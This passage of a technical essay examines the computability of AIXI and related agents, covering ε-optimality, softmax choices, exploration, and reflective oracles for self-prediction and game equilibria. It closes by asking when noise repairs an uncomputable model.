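The same idea works for any limit-computable values. An agent can avoid switching forever between tied actions by keeping its current choice until another action's estimate is better by more than ε/2. Since the estimates converge, it switches only finitely often and ends with an action within ε of the best. Leike and Hutter's proof instead rounds the values to multiples of ε/2. The result also applies to AIXI, because the mixture is itself an environment that may stall.

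The lower bounds for AIXI are weaker than Leike and Hutter's abstract suggests. They state there that AIXI is not limit computable, but their Π⁰₂ result is about AINU in a specially built environment, and they prove only that exact AIXI is uncomputable. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) write more cautiously in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that AIXI may be as hard as Δ⁰₃. If AIXI faced ties between actions after only finitely many histories for some universal machine, a program could store the right actions for those histories, and exact AIXI would be limit computable for that machine. Leike and Hutter leave a version of this question open.

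### Why the learner is still stuck

In the first two-button example, a late halt hardly matters because the right button has to return a reward in every round while program n runs. An environment that may stall doesn't have to return a reward until the program halts. Discounting applies to rounds, not to computing time, so a late halt can then matter as much as an early one, as it does in M.

Leike and Hutter use this to construct a universal machine for which even an ε-optimal AIXI is uncomputable. They take the usual mixture with weight 1/8 and add a special environment with weight 1/2. The special environment behaves exactly like the mixture until the observations encode a number n as a row of 1s followed by a 0. After that, the left button gives a reward of 1/2 in every round. The right button gives a reward of 1 in every round if program n halts, and otherwise the environment stalls.

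Up to that point the special environment and the usual mixture make the same predictions, so their weights stay in the ratio four to one and the agent gives the special environment a probability of 4/5. If program n halts, this environment contributes 4/5 to the value of pressing right and 2/5 to the value of pressing left. If program n never halts, it contributes 0 to the value of pressing right and 2/5 to the value of pressing left. The usual mixture can shift the comparison by at most 1/5, so the correct button is always better by at least 1/5. Leike and Hutter use a cruder bound of 1/8 and conclude that any policy within ε = 1/9 of optimal solves the halting problem.

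Tolerance therefore makes planning computable for an agent that knows a computable environment, but not for a learner that has to consider every environment. The learner's estimates, like M's predictions, depend on which programs will ever respond, and whether they do can change the values by far more than ε.

Leike and Hutter prove that exactly optimal AIXI is uncomputable for every universal machine. If a program could compute AIXI's policy, there would be a computable environment that gives no reward while the agent follows that policy and a reward of 1 forever once it departs. AIXI would learn that its policy gets no reward there, so its expected reward would fall towards zero. But the environment has a fixed positive weight in the mixture, so the expected reward for departing would be at least that weight. AIXI would eventually depart from its own policy, which is a contradiction. An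 ε-optimal agent can avoid the contradiction if its probability for this environment stays below ε, so the argument does not show that ε-optimal AIXI is uncomputable for every machine.

### Choosing at random

Another way to deal with ties is to choose at random, with probabilities that rise smoothly with value. The usual rule is softmax, and *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) describes a version of AIXI that uses it. If V(a) is the value of taking action a and then acting optimally, the agent takes a with probability

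$$P(a) = \frac{e^{V(a)/T}}{\sum_b e^{V(b)/T}}$$

The temperature T determines how strongly the agent prefers better actions. In the first two-button example with T = 0.01, it presses right with probability 0.998 if program n halts at step 3, 0.500012 if it halts at step 20, and 0.5 if it never halts. A program can approximate these probabilities without determining whether there is a tie.

*Softmax is $1/2$-Lipschitz* (2025) proves that an error of at most x in every value changes each probability by at most x/(2T). With T = 0.01, values accurate to 0.0001 give probabilities accurate to 0.005. The constant 1/(2T) is half the one in *On the Properties of the Softmax Function* (2017).

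The agent can also get these probabilities by adding independent noise from a suitable distribution to each action's value and taking the action with the largest sum. Ties have probability zero, so if the values are computable, a program almost surely finds the largest sum after finitely many digits.

Choosing actions at random loses little value when the temperature T is low. With N actions, the expected loss per choice is at most T ln N, a standard bound that also appears in *Inference on Optimal Policy Values and Other Irregular Functionals via Softmax Smoothing* (2025). For two actions and T = 0.01, the bound is about 0.007.

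The action probabilities are at least as hard to compute as the differences between the actions' values, because V(a) − V(b) = T ln(P(a)/P(b)). The probabilities are computable for AIMU and limit computable for AIXI. With the special universal machine, no program can compute AIXI's probabilities, even at a high temperature. At T = 1, AIXI would press right with probability at least 0.549 if program n halts and at most 0.451 if it does not, so a program that could estimate this probability to within 0.04 for every n would solve the halting problem. No program can draw actions with these probabilities either, because another program could then compute the probabilities by running the first on all possible sequences of coin flips.

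### Rewards before the world stalls

The value formula at the start of this section counts every reward the agent receives, even if the environment later stalls. Leike and Hutter call this the recursive value. Hutter's original definition, the iterative value, counts only rewards in histories that continue. The one-line formula for AIXI uses the iterative value, because it includes only programs that respond in all m rounds. For an agent that lives forever, Hutter let m grow without limit.

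Suppose one button gives a reward of 1, after which the world ends, and another gives a reward of 0.01, followed by rewards of 0 in every later round. An agent that uses iterative value presses the second button because it ignores rewards in a history that ends. Leike and Hutter therefore regard recursive value as the better definition of expected reward.

The choice between recursive and iterative value also affects computability. If rewards are never negative, looking further ahead can only increase the recursive value, so a program can approximate it from below. With iterative value, looking further ahead can also remove rewards, because another history may turn out to stall. The upper bound then rises to Δ⁰₄ for optimal AIXI and to Δ⁰₃ for ε-optimal AIXI. Under this definition, even the ε-optimal agent is not limit computable for some universal machine. The choice makes no difference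 to AIMU, because its environment never stalls. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that it also doesn't change the levels for an agent with a fixed lifetime.

Wyeth and Hutter also offer an interpretation in which the lost probability represents ignorance about what happens next. The recursive value is then the expected reward under the worst possible continuation, provided that rewards can be zero but never negative. If rewards could be negative, a stall would spare the agent future losses, and in general a program could no longer approximate the value from below.

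### Agents that explore enough

An ε-optimal action is nearly optimal according to AIXI's own beliefs, which may be badly wrong. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) gives an example in which an agent earns a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly. With a poorly chosen universal machine, AIXI follows a policy that predicts only one bit in three correctly, which is worse than random guessing. It never tries another policy because its prior gives so much weight to worlds where any departure from this one brings zero reward forever.

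A weaker goal is weak asymptotic optimality, which requires that, in every computable environment, the gap between a policy's value and the best possible value tends to zero when averaged over all rounds so far. AIXI does not achieve this, but Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp does. BayesExp estimates how much it could learn about the environment within its planning horizon. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, it spends the whole horizon exploring. Otherwise it takes one action from AIXI's policy. The threshold shrinks slowly enough that the share of rounds spent exploring tends to zero.

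The best known upper bound for BayesExp is Δ⁰₃ because it uses exactly optimal policies for both reward and information. Leike and Hutter replace these with nearly optimal policies, with a tolerance of 2⁻ᵗ for reward in round t and half the threshold for information. They prove that the resulting agent is limit computable and still weakly asymptotically optimal. The comparison with the threshold should also have some slack, because a program may be unable to detect when the expected information exactly equals the threshold. The discounting must not make the horizon grow too fast. If each round counts 99 percent as much as the one before, a threshold of 1/√t is suitable, and an exploration phase that starts in round one million lasts 688 rounds.

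Softmax choices would be a poor substitute for this kind of exploration, which has to continue for a whole horizon. An agent that takes a particular unusual action with 1 percent probability each round would complete a ten-round plan of such actions about once in 10²⁰ attempts. Thompson sampling uses randomness more effectively, because the agent draws one environment at random from its current beliefs and acts optimally for it over a whole horizon. Leike proves that the expected gap between the agent's value and the best possible value tends to zero.

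These guarantees don't rule out irreversible mistakes. Suppose one button gives a reward of 1 forever and the other gives 0 forever, and the agent cannot know which is which. If it presses the wrong one, all later actions are equally useless, so they all count as optimal. Leike points out that an asymptotically optimal agent even has to enter such traps, in case they contain something valuable. He also shows that if the agent can always recover from its mistakes and the discounting meets mild conditions, asymptotic optimality in expectation makes the average reward lost per round tend to zero.

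### What limit computability is worth

Leike and Hutter require an ideal agent to be limit computable. Their modified explorer and ε-optimal AIXI meet this requirement, but the iterative version of AIXI fails it, at least for some universal machines, and they expect BayesExp to fail it too. They wrote in 2015 that a model would be useless as a guide to practical research without an anytime algorithm, one whose latest guess is available at any time.

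But an anytime algorithm with no known rate of convergence gives an agent no usable guarantee, because the agent has to act in every round and often cannot undo its actions. An agent that computes for a set time before each action is computable, like the forecaster with a fixed schedule. So for Leike and Hutter's special universal machine, its policy must fall short of optimal by more than 1/9 after some history. For example, it might press left because program n is still running when the time is up, although program n halts much later.

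*Iterative Optimization of Multidimensional Functions on Turing Machines* makes the same point about numerical algorithms, which can bound their remaining error only if the optimum is computable.

Wyeth and Hutter note that approximations from below can help prove that the computable agent AIXItl converges, if its proof system is strong enough. An agent could also use such approximations to confirm, before its first action, that pressing left is worth at least 0.4. But to know that pressing left is nearly optimal, it would also need an upper bound on the value of pressing right, which would require knowing which programs will never respond.

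Leike accepts that guarantees for a finite number of rounds would be better, but considers them impossible in such a general setting without further assumptions. Limit computability is therefore a reasonable minimum requirement. It rules out ideals that no computer can approach, but it gives an agent no way to know when to stop computing and act.

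## Predictors that include themselves

An agent that shares its world with similar agents needs accurate hypotheses about how they predict and act. Neither AIXI nor an agent that uses the computable mixture over simple maps has an accurate hypothesis about a world that contains a copy of itself. Adding hypotheses to the list makes the predictor more powerful, and the new predictor is usually missing from the larger list too. This obstacle is a result of diagonalization, and randomness can remove it in this case.

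### A program that does the opposite

Suppose an oracle answers questions of the form "Does this program output 1 with probability above p?", even about programs that use the same oracle. Kleene's theorem allows a program to refer to its own code, so we can write a program that queries the oracle about whether it will itself output 1 with probability above 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. An oracle that always answers yes is wrong because the program then never outputs 1, and one that always answers no is wrong because the program then always outputs 1.

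Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) point out in *Reflective Oracles* that a halting oracle does not help, because it makes every ordinary program predictable but not the programs that use the oracle themselves. Their solution is an oracle that sometimes answers at random. If it answers yes with probability q, the program above outputs 1 with probability 1 − q. At q = 1/2, this probability equals the threshold, so neither answer is wrong. No other value works. With q = 0.4, for example, the program would output 1 with probability 0.6, so the oracle would have to answer yes every time.

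The right probability of answering yes depends on the program. If a program asks the oracle whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above 0.3, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no, the oracle must answer yes with probability 0.7.

### Reflective oracles

A reflective oracle takes a program T, an input x and a fraction p, and follows two rules:

$$P(T(x) = 1) > p \;\Rightarrow\; \text{yes} \qquad\qquad P(T(x) = 0) > 1 - p \;\Rightarrow\; \text{no}$$

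In all other cases, the oracle may give either answer or choose at random with fresh coin flips each time. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) uses this definition. If T always outputs a bit, either answer is allowed only when p is exactly the probability of a 1. If T may run forever, either answer can be allowed over a range of p. Suppose T outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5 and runs forever with probability 0.2. The oracle must then answer yes for p below 0.3 and no for p above 0.5, but either answer is allowed in between. A stricter definition requires a single crossover point in this range, such as 0.42, with yes below it, no above it and random answers only at that point.

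Fallenstein and colleagues use a fixed-point theorem to prove that one oracle can follow these rules for all programs at once, even though every answer may affect the programs that other questions are about. They consider tables that list the chance of a yes for every question and the chance of a 1 for every program. From any such table, we can work out which new tables the rules allow. The new chance of a yes must be 1 if the program's chance of a 1 is above p and 0 if it is below p, and can be anything if the two are equal. A program's new chance of a 1 is the average of the old chances for the states it may be in one step later. A table describes a reflective oracle if it is among the new tables that it allows.

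The program that does the opposite shows why the oracle must sometimes answer at random. Its part of the table is a single number, q. If q is below 1/2, the program outputs 1 more than half the time, so the rules allow only a new value of 1. If q is above 1/2, they allow only 0. At 1/2 they allow every value from 0 to 1. The graph of allowed values is therefore a step from 1 down to 0 with the jump filled in, and it has a fixed point at 1/2, where the new value can equal the old one. If the oracle never answers at random, q can only be 0 or 1, and neither is a fixed point.

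Ky Fan's 1952 infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's theorem extends this to the whole table. The theorem requires the set of allowed values to have no gaps, and allowing random answers fills the gap between yes and no. It guarantees that a suitable table exists but doesn't show how to find one.

### Completing programs that stall

With the stricter kind of oracle, a program can find the crossover point by repeated halving. If the point is 0.42, the oracle answers no at 1/2, yes at 1/4, yes at 3/8 and no at 7/16, and twenty questions are enough to locate it to within one millionth. The program can then assign probability 0.42 to a 1 and 0.58 to a 0. In the example above, this splits the missing probability of 0.2 into 0.12 for the 1 and 0.08 for the 0. Leike and colleagues call this completion, and applying it after every string turns a semimeasure into a proper probability distribution.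 The search never runs T, so it works even if T stalls.

Completion also lets a program with the oracle list a class of hypotheses that are all proper distributions. It does this by listing every program that uses the oracle and completing each one. No program can list all the computable probability distributions without including defective ones.

We can still try to diagonalize. Let a new program predict the nth bit by using the oracle to find which bit the nth program on the list is more likely to output, and then outputting the other one. The new program also uses the oracle, so it is on the list, say in position 1,000. For the thousandth bit, it has to output the opposite of the bit it is more likely to output. There is no contradiction, because the oracle answers at random and the program outputs each bit half the time.

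### A class that contains its own best predictor

Leike and colleagues build a Solomonoff-style mixture of all the distributions on this list and prove that the mixture, once completed, is on the list too. With weights like those in M, predictions would again be ratios of sums that a program can approximate only from below. The mixture program Q avoids this by asking the oracle about itself. If Q̄ is the completed version of Q, the chance that Q outputs the bit a after a string x is

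$$Q(a \mid x) = \frac{\sum_{\nu} w(\nu)\,\nu(xa)}{\bar{Q}(x)}$$

Q can find the denominator to any accuracy by repeated halving, without running itself, so it can approximate the ratio from below, which is enough to sample from these probabilities. Completion only adds probability, so Q̄(xa) is at least the sum in the numerator. Q̄ therefore dominates every distribution on the list, and the usual regret bound applies.

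The list includes hypotheses that use the forecasts of Q̄ itself. One is the source in Putnam's argument. Whenever Q̄ favours one bit, however slightly, this source outputs the other with certainty, and Q̄ loses more than one bit relative to the source. If the source has weight 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, the expected regret of Q̄ is at most 1,000 bits, so this happens fewer than 1,000 times on average. At every other step, Q̄ gives each bit a probability of exactly 1/2. Q̄ therefore learns the source built to defeat it, which no computable predictor can do.

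The oracle also handles ties between actions. To compare two actions with values V(a) and V(b), an agent can ask whether the following program outputs 1 with probability above 1/2:

$$P(\text{output } 1) = \frac{V(a) - V(b) + 1}{2}$$

If the values are 0.7 and 0.6, this probability is 0.55, so the oracle answers yes and the agent takes a. If the values are equal, the probability is exactly 1/2 and either answer is fine. Leike and colleagues prove that, for every environment on the list, a program with the oracle can follow an exactly optimal policy. Deterministic optimal policies also exist, but a program typically cannot compute them even with the oracle.

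### Agents that predict each other

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The first player wins if the coins match, and the second wins if they differ. If both players were deterministic and could predict each other perfectly, the loser would always want to switch, so no pair of choices would be stable.

Suppose each player instead uses a reflective oracle to compare the two actions. Let r and s be the probabilities that the first and second players show heads. By the formula above, the first player asks the oracle whether s is above 1/2, and the second asks whether 1 − r is above 1/2. The only consistent solution is r = s = 1/2. This is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that such agents play a Nash equilibrium exactly when the oracle follows its rules on the agents' questions.

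Those agents know each other's programs, but players who have to learn about each other need a suitable prior. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed in 1993 that Bayesian players in a repeated game end up playing close to a Nash equilibrium if each gives positive probability to the strategies the others use. They called this condition a grain of truth. The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that includes the best strategies for players who believe their opponents' strategies come from that class.

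Small classes with this property are easy to find. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Both do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. In the repeated game, one such class contains the strategies that cooperate until some fixed round, or forever, but defect permanently once the opponent defects. Whatever weights a player gives to these strategies, the best response is one of them. But if we add tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, the best response is no longer in the class.

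Leike and colleagues solve the grain of truth problem for a very large class that includes every strategy a program can follow with a reflective oracle. Leike notes that a Bayesian agent can then have a grain of truth even when its environment contains other, equally powerful Bayesian agents.

### What the oracle costs

The predictor Q̄ is computable only with the oracle's help, and no program can compute a reflective oracle, even roughly. Suppose a program could estimate the oracle's chance of answering yes to within δ = 1/3 for every question. A second program could use it to estimate the oracle's answer to a question about its own output, then output the opposite. The second program uses neither coin flips nor the oracle, so it outputs one particular bit with certainty, and the oracle's chance of answering yes to that question must be exactly 0 or 1. An estimate within 1/3 distinguishes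 these cases, so the second program would contradict the oracle, which is impossible.

However, Leike and colleagues show that some reflective oracle is limit computable. At stage k, their search considers tables that answer the first k questions, with each chance of a yes rounded to a multiple of 2⁻ᵏ. It runs the programs for at most k steps and rejects any table that conflicts with their output so far. It then extends a surviving table to the next stage, and backtracks if no extension survives. There are 729 possible tables at stage 3 and about 10³⁰ at stage 10. Because the number at each stage is finite, the search changes its answer to any one question by a large amount only finitely often. But it can't determine when the last such change has happened, because a program that first outputs a 1 after a billion steps may rule out a table that had survived until then.

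With this oracle, Q̄'s predictions are limit computable, the same level as M's. The exactly optimal policies are also limit computable, whereas for AIXI the best general result at that level covers only ε-optimal policies.

A limit-computable reflective oracle cannot solve the halting problem. If it could, a program could use the halting answers to compute the oracle and then do the opposite of what it predicts. Other reflective oracles can be more powerful, because the crossover point for a program that loops on every input can take any value. For such a program, an oracle could set the crossover point on input n to 0.9 if program n halts and to 0.1 if it does not.

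All the agents also need to use the same oracle. If two drivers approach each other and share a reflective oracle, they may both keep left, both keep right or each choose at random. Drivers with different oracles could each choose optimally according to their own oracle and still crash. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024) extend these results in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, but find it hard to justify assuming a shared oracle. They tentatively suggest that the assumption might suit members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind. It seems most natural for a single agent that uses one oracle to predict both itself and its environment.

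### Known and unknown games

Leike and colleagues suggested that their class meets Kalai and Lehrer's conditions, but they did not construct the strategies in detail. Wyeth and colleagues construct them for repeated games with known, computable payoffs in which the players see each other's moves. Each player's prior for an opponent is a single strategy that dominates the class. They prove that, for every ε, with probability 1, play eventually stays ε-close to an ε-Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than ε by changing strategy.

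Bayesian players may fail to reach an equilibrium if they do not know the game. Suppose that in matching pennies the first player repeats heads, heads, tails, and the second always shows heads. The first wins two thirds of the rounds and the second wins one third. Either could do better by playing differently, but neither will try anything else if its prior discourages exploration as strongly as the prior that kept AIXI predicting only one bit in three correctly.

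Thompson sampling avoids this problem because it explores at random. Building on the 2016 paper, Wyeth and colleagues prove that some limit-computable strategies of this kind work in every computable multiplayer game. For every ε > 0, the probability that a given player's strategy is within ε of its best response tends to 1. The players don't need to know the rules, or even that other players exist, but they may never learn how to respond to situations that do not arise.

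### Agents that predict their own actions

Wyeth and colleagues also let the agent be uncertain about its own future actions. Instead of planning those actions, the agent predicts them with a dominant mixture of strategies and takes the action with the best predicted outcome. They prove that the resulting strategy belongs to the same class, so the agent can have a correct hypothesis about itself.

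*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, which researchers at Google and several universities published in November 2025, combines the two predictions. Each of its hypotheses describes a whole universe, including the agent. With reflective oracles, a prior that covers all computable universes can contain a grain of truth. The paper proves that agents with a grain of truth converge to an ε-subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent's strategy is within ε of the best one according to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about itself and about how its choices relate to those of others.

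Such agents may cooperate where standard game theory predicts defection. In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, the players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets 0. An agent that is 90 percent sure the other will choose as it does expects 2.7 from cooperating and 1.4 from defecting, so it cooperates. The agents of Fallenstein and colleagues would defect, because they consider only what their own action causes, and defecting earns 1 or 2 more whatever the other player does.

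The paper also proves that, under a Solomonoff-style prior, an agent's policy always carries some information about its environment. Universes that contain similar agents have shorter descriptions, so the prior gives them more weight. But the equilibrium is subjective, and an agent that always defects may never find out what would have happened if it had cooperated.

### Hypotheses about part of the data

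In *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, Kusum (2026) shows that a predictor can learn partial rules if its own hypotheses have access to its forecasts. Suppose every even bit repeats the bit before it, while the odd bits follow no computable pattern. Tor Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane had constructed a sequence like this on which M never fully learns the rule. They used M's own predictions to choose the odd bits so that M's probability for the correct even bit is clearly below 1 infinitely often. M's convergence theorem does not apply because the complete sequence has no computable source.

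Kusum's partial models give a lower and an upper bound on the probability of a 1 after each history. For the repeating rule, both bounds equal the previous bit at even positions, and they are 0 and 1 at odd positions. Let d_t be the distance from the predictor's forecast at step t to the interval between the bounds. If a program of K bits computes the bounds, then for every source that respects them, even an uncomputable one,

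$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} d_t^2\right] \leq \frac{(K + C)\ln 2}{2}$$

where C is a constant that does not depend on the bounds or the source. If K + C is 100 bits, the forecast is more than 0.1 outside the interval at most about 3,500 times on average.

The proof compares the predictor with a corrected copy of itself. If the predictor assigns probability 0.4 to a 1 but the interval runs from 0.6 to 0.8, the copy assigns 0.6. At odd positions in the example, the copy keeps the original forecast. A program with the oracle can compute the copy, so the copy is one of the predictor's hypotheses, and dominance limits how much better its predictions can be. The argument would not work for M, because M's hypotheses cannot access its predictions.

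Kusum uses the same method to show that the forecasts are calibrated on every sequence. If the predictor keeps giving probabilities between 0.6 and 0.8, the share of 1s on those occasions approaches that range, provided that forecasts near the ends of the range are given less weight. In a final theorem, Kusum constructs a predictor whose forecasts encode every hypothesis in its class. To do this, it changes at most one forecast along any sequence, which adds at most 1.6 bits of loss. Kusum leaves open whether the standard predictor has the same property.

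### Knowing one's own probabilities approximately

Limited precision can prevent a similar contradiction in logic. Alfred Tarski proved in the 1930s that a sufficiently expressive language cannot define truth for its own sentences, because it could then form a sentence that states its own falsehood. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) announced a "loophole" in this theorem, which Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász had found. Their paper, *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*, gives sentences probabilities and adds a symbol for those probabilities to the language. It requires that, for every sentence φ and all fractions a and b,

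$$a < P(\varphi) < b \;\Rightarrow\; P\big(a < P(\varphi) < b\big) = 1$$

The system therefore knows its own probabilities to within any tolerance δ, however small, but it need not know them exactly.

Let G be the sentence "The probability of G is below 1/2". If G had probability 0.4, the system would be certain that this probability lay between 0.3 and 0.45. It would then be certain of G, so G would have probability 1, not 0.4. If G had probability 0.6, the system would be certain that G was false, so G would have probability 0. The same reasoning rules out every value except 1/2. If the system knew that the probability was exactly 1/2, it would again be certain that G was false. But it knows only that the probability lies in each open interval around 1/2, and every such interval contains numbers both below and above 1/2. These intervals don't settle whether G is true, so the system can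 consistently give G a probability of 1/2.

Repeated halving with a reflective oracle can locate a crossover point to any accuracy, but it likewise cannot confirm that the point is exactly 1/2.

The 2013 proof also uses a fixed-point theorem. It shows that a system can consistently have nearly exact beliefs about its own beliefs, but it gives no method for computing the probabilities. A reader of *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, a blog post about the draft, objected that the paper does not show that the language itself can define these probabilities. The objection seems fair if "definability" means definability by a formula in the original language.

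### Why independent noise is no substitute

Independent noise on the answers would not have resolved the original contradiction. Suppose the oracle chooses yes or no, and a channel then flips its answer with probability η = 0.1. If the oracle chooses yes, the program outputs 1 with probability 0.1, and if it chooses no, with probability 0.9, so the oracle is wrong either way. The same happens for every η below 1/2, and at η = 1/2 the answers carry no information.

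Noise on the probability itself works better for this program. If the oracle adds bell-curve noise with σ = 0.01 to the probability of a 1 before comparing it with the threshold, its chance of answering yes changes smoothly with that probability, and the program settles at 1/2. But this oracle makes mistakes near every threshold. If asked whether a program outputs 1 with probability above 1/2 when the true value is 0.505, it would wrongly answer no about 31 percent of the time. It would still solve the halting problem, because a program that outputs 1 if program n halts, and otherwise runs forever, outputs 1 with probability either 1 or 0. A reflective oracle avoids solving the halting problem because it can treat a program that runs forever as if it output a bit. It also never gives a wrong answer about a program that always outputs a bit.

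Independent noise can even undo what the oracle achieves. Dean Foster and Peyton Young showed in 2001 that adding a small random real number to each payoff almost surely stops rational players from learning to predict each other. In matching pennies, a player has a reason to randomize only if both actions have exactly the same expected value, and random changes to the payoffs almost surely break such ties.

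Wyeth and colleagues reply that their theorem covers only games that a program can compute with the oracle's help, which excludes almost all games with random real payoffs. In the games it does cover, the oracle's completions of stalling programs can make the two values exactly equal. The reply is correct, but the result then depends on exact ties, which the noise in softmax choices almost always breaks.

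## When noise repairs a model and when it replaces it

Whether noise helps depends on what causes the uncomputability and where the noise enters. Random payoffs almost surely break the ties that a reflective oracle depends on, while random errors in a thermometer make conditioning on its readings computable.

| Case | Source of the uncomputability | Where noise or tolerance enters | What becomes computable | What is lost |
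|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditioning on an exact reading | Halting times that affect ever finer digits | Error of size σ in the reading | The conditional distribution | Whatever digits finer than σ would reveal |
| Long-run statistics of a bounded system | A limit over infinite time | Displacement of size σ at every step | The ergodic measures, for almost every σ | The statistics of the exact system |
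| Analog network with arbitrary weights | Halting answers in the digits of a weight | Noise in every unit | Every set it recognizes, by some finite automaton | Unlimited memory |
| Solomonoff's prior M | Programs that may never print another bit | Flipped bits (η) or rounded predictions (δ) | Nothing useful | Accuracy |
| Mixture over simple maps | No program can list all computable distributions | Noise that limits the world's memory | A predictor whose average regret tends to zero | Worlds with unlimited memory or an equal predictor |
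| Planning in a known, computable environment | Ties between actions | Tolerance ε on reward | An ε-optimal action | Up to ε of the value |
| AIXI | Ties, and programs that may never respond | Tolerance ε on reward | Nothing in general, though ε-optimal actions are limit computable | Up to ε of the value |
| Self-prediction | Diagonalization | Random answers at the threshold | Nothing without the oracle, which can be limit computable | A predictor that a program can run |

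### Three conditions for a repair

Noise repairs a model if the noisy version still does the job for which people wanted the exact one. If the noisy version does a different job, the noise has replaced the model, however useful the new one is. A repair should meet three conditions:

- The noise is really present in whatever the model describes.
- The noise removes the actual source of the uncomputability.
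- The claims for which people built the ideal still hold for the noisy version.

People have to state those claims before they add the noise. Otherwise they can drop any claim that fails and call the result a repair.

Measurement with a thermometer meets all three conditions. The errors are real, and they erase the digits that depend on late halting times. The claim in question is that an agent should believe what its evidence supports, and its evidence is the noisy reading. The noisy conditional distribution is therefore the exact answer to the agent's question, whether or not it approximates the answer for a perfect thermometer.

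The model must use the thermometer's actual noise, though. Suppose σ is actually 0.005 but the agent assumes 0.01. In Ackerman and colleagues' main construction, a program that halts at step 6 then leaves a ripple 0.056 high in the density of the readings, but the agent calculates a height of 0.00013 and ignores it. Assuming the larger σ makes the calculation easier but causes the agent to discard evidence.

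The theorem also requires a program that computes the density of the error, and a laboratory may have a good model of its errors without such a program. Ackerman and colleagues point out that the density is computable if the noise is smooth enough. By a theorem of Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards, it is enough that a program can compute the chance that the error is below any given value, and that this chance is a twice continuously differentiable function of the value. In general, a computable function can have a continuous derivative that is uncomputable, and John Myhill constructed an example in 1971.

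Draughts in a room are as real as errors in a thermometer, so an agent modelling a physical system again needs the noisy statistics, and the theorem can repair its model. But the theorem doesn't answer a mathematician's question about the exact rule f(x) = ax(1 − x), because that rule contains no noise.

Bounded precision can destroy a model's long-run statistics when noise would preserve them. Suppose a point on a circle of circumference 1 moves by doubling its position at each step and dropping the whole-number part. Almost every exact trajectory spreads evenly around the circle. If a computer stores the position with 53 binary digits, each doubling removes one digit, so the trajectory reaches 0 within 53 steps and stays there. The rounded system is easy to compute, but its long-run statistics are wrong. Independent noise at every step would preserve the even spread because it keeps supplying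 new random digits.

### Solomonoff induction and AIXI

Noise may really flip some of the bits that a Solomonoff predictor receives, but it does not change which programs will ever print another bit. No algorithm can decide this for every program, so the cause of the uncomputability remains.

The mixture over simple maps comes closer to a repair. Noise is a real feature of a bounded world, and it frees a predictor from having to cover every computable source. Whether the mixture repairs M depends on what the predictor is for. Solomonoff wanted a predictor that could learn any computable pattern, which the mixture cannot do. A physicist who wants to forecast one bounded, noisy system loses much less, mainly the guarantee that total regret stays below a constant.

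For AIXI, the tolerance ε is a permitted loss of value rather than noise, so it is justified only if people are indifferent to a loss of that size. When values lie between 0 and 1, a loss of 0.01 can mean slightly less reward in every round or a 1 percent chance of losing all future reward. An agent with ε = 0.01 is allowed either loss, but the people who rely on it might accept only the first. If they accept both, the tolerance repairs planning in a known, computable environment, where ties are the only obstacle, but it does not repair AIXI, whose estimates also depend on programs that may never produce output.

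The random answers of a reflective oracle remove the contradiction in self-prediction. But the probabilities of those answers must be consistent with every program that uses the oracle, and no known physical source of noise produces such probabilities.

### A limit with no known rate

Saying that a noisy model approximates the exact one could mean either that a small enough σ exists for every accuracy or that a program can find one. For conditioning, a small enough σ exists, but no program can find it in general. For some dynamical systems, no small enough σ exists.

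Repeating a calculation with less and less noise is a common numerical check, but it can mislead in the simple version of Ackerman and colleagues' construction, where a fair coin picks either program m or a program that loops forever. Suppose program m halts at step 40, and a researcher takes a reading in the middle of one of the ripple's cells, well inside the interval. The researcher calculates the probability that program m was running, first with σ = 0.01 and then with σ ten times smaller each time. The first eleven answers are all 0.5 to ten decimal places, but at σ = 10⁻¹³ the answer changes to about 0.57 or 0.41, depending on the cell. If program m halted at step 400, more than a hundred identical answers would come before the change, so even a long run of them doesn't show that the calculation has converged.

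A series of noisy models with ever smaller σ therefore computes the exact answer only in the limit, the same weakness as estimating M by running programs for longer and longer. The better defence of a noisy model is that the system being modelled actually has noise of that size.

### Is uncomputability an artefact?

Some would say this defence is always available. Physical reasoners have noisy instruments and finite memories, so they can distinguish only finitely many readings and situations. Any finite set of questions has a finite table of right answers, and some program contains that table. On this view, uncomputability is an artefact of models with infinite precision and unlimited time.

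The argument is strong for forecasts of bounded physical systems. But a finite table also exists for the first million halting problems, and no general method can produce such tables. In finite problems, uncomputability shows up as running times nobody can predict. Among Turing machines with five states and two symbols that halt on a blank tape, the slowest takes 47,176,870 steps. With six states, at least one machine takes more than 10^10^...^10 steps to halt, where the tower of exponents contains fifteen 10s.

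No physical computer will run that long, so whether the six-state machine halts doesn't affect physical forecasts. But it is still a definite mathematical question, as are many conjectures about whole numbers. These questions are about exact objects, which contain no noise.

The argument also has to assume that nature is computable. The statistician Mark Schervish remarked in 1985, in a comment that Sterkenburg quotes, that as far as he knew nature is not "hampered by the same computability restrictions as statisticians are". Noise does not remove the need for this assumption, because noisy readings of the uncomputable number h still average out to h. The theorem about noisy dynamics avoids such cases only by assuming a computable rule.

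Sterkenburg uses the remark to introduce a different goal, which is to predict about as well as any computable method. If nature may be uncomputable, nobody can promise a predictor that succeeds in every world. The new goal resembles Hans Reichenbach's defence of induction, which concedes that induction may fail but holds that it will succeed if any method can. The mixture over all computable distributions meets this goal, but statisticians cannot use it because it is not itself computable.

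### The ideal as a standard

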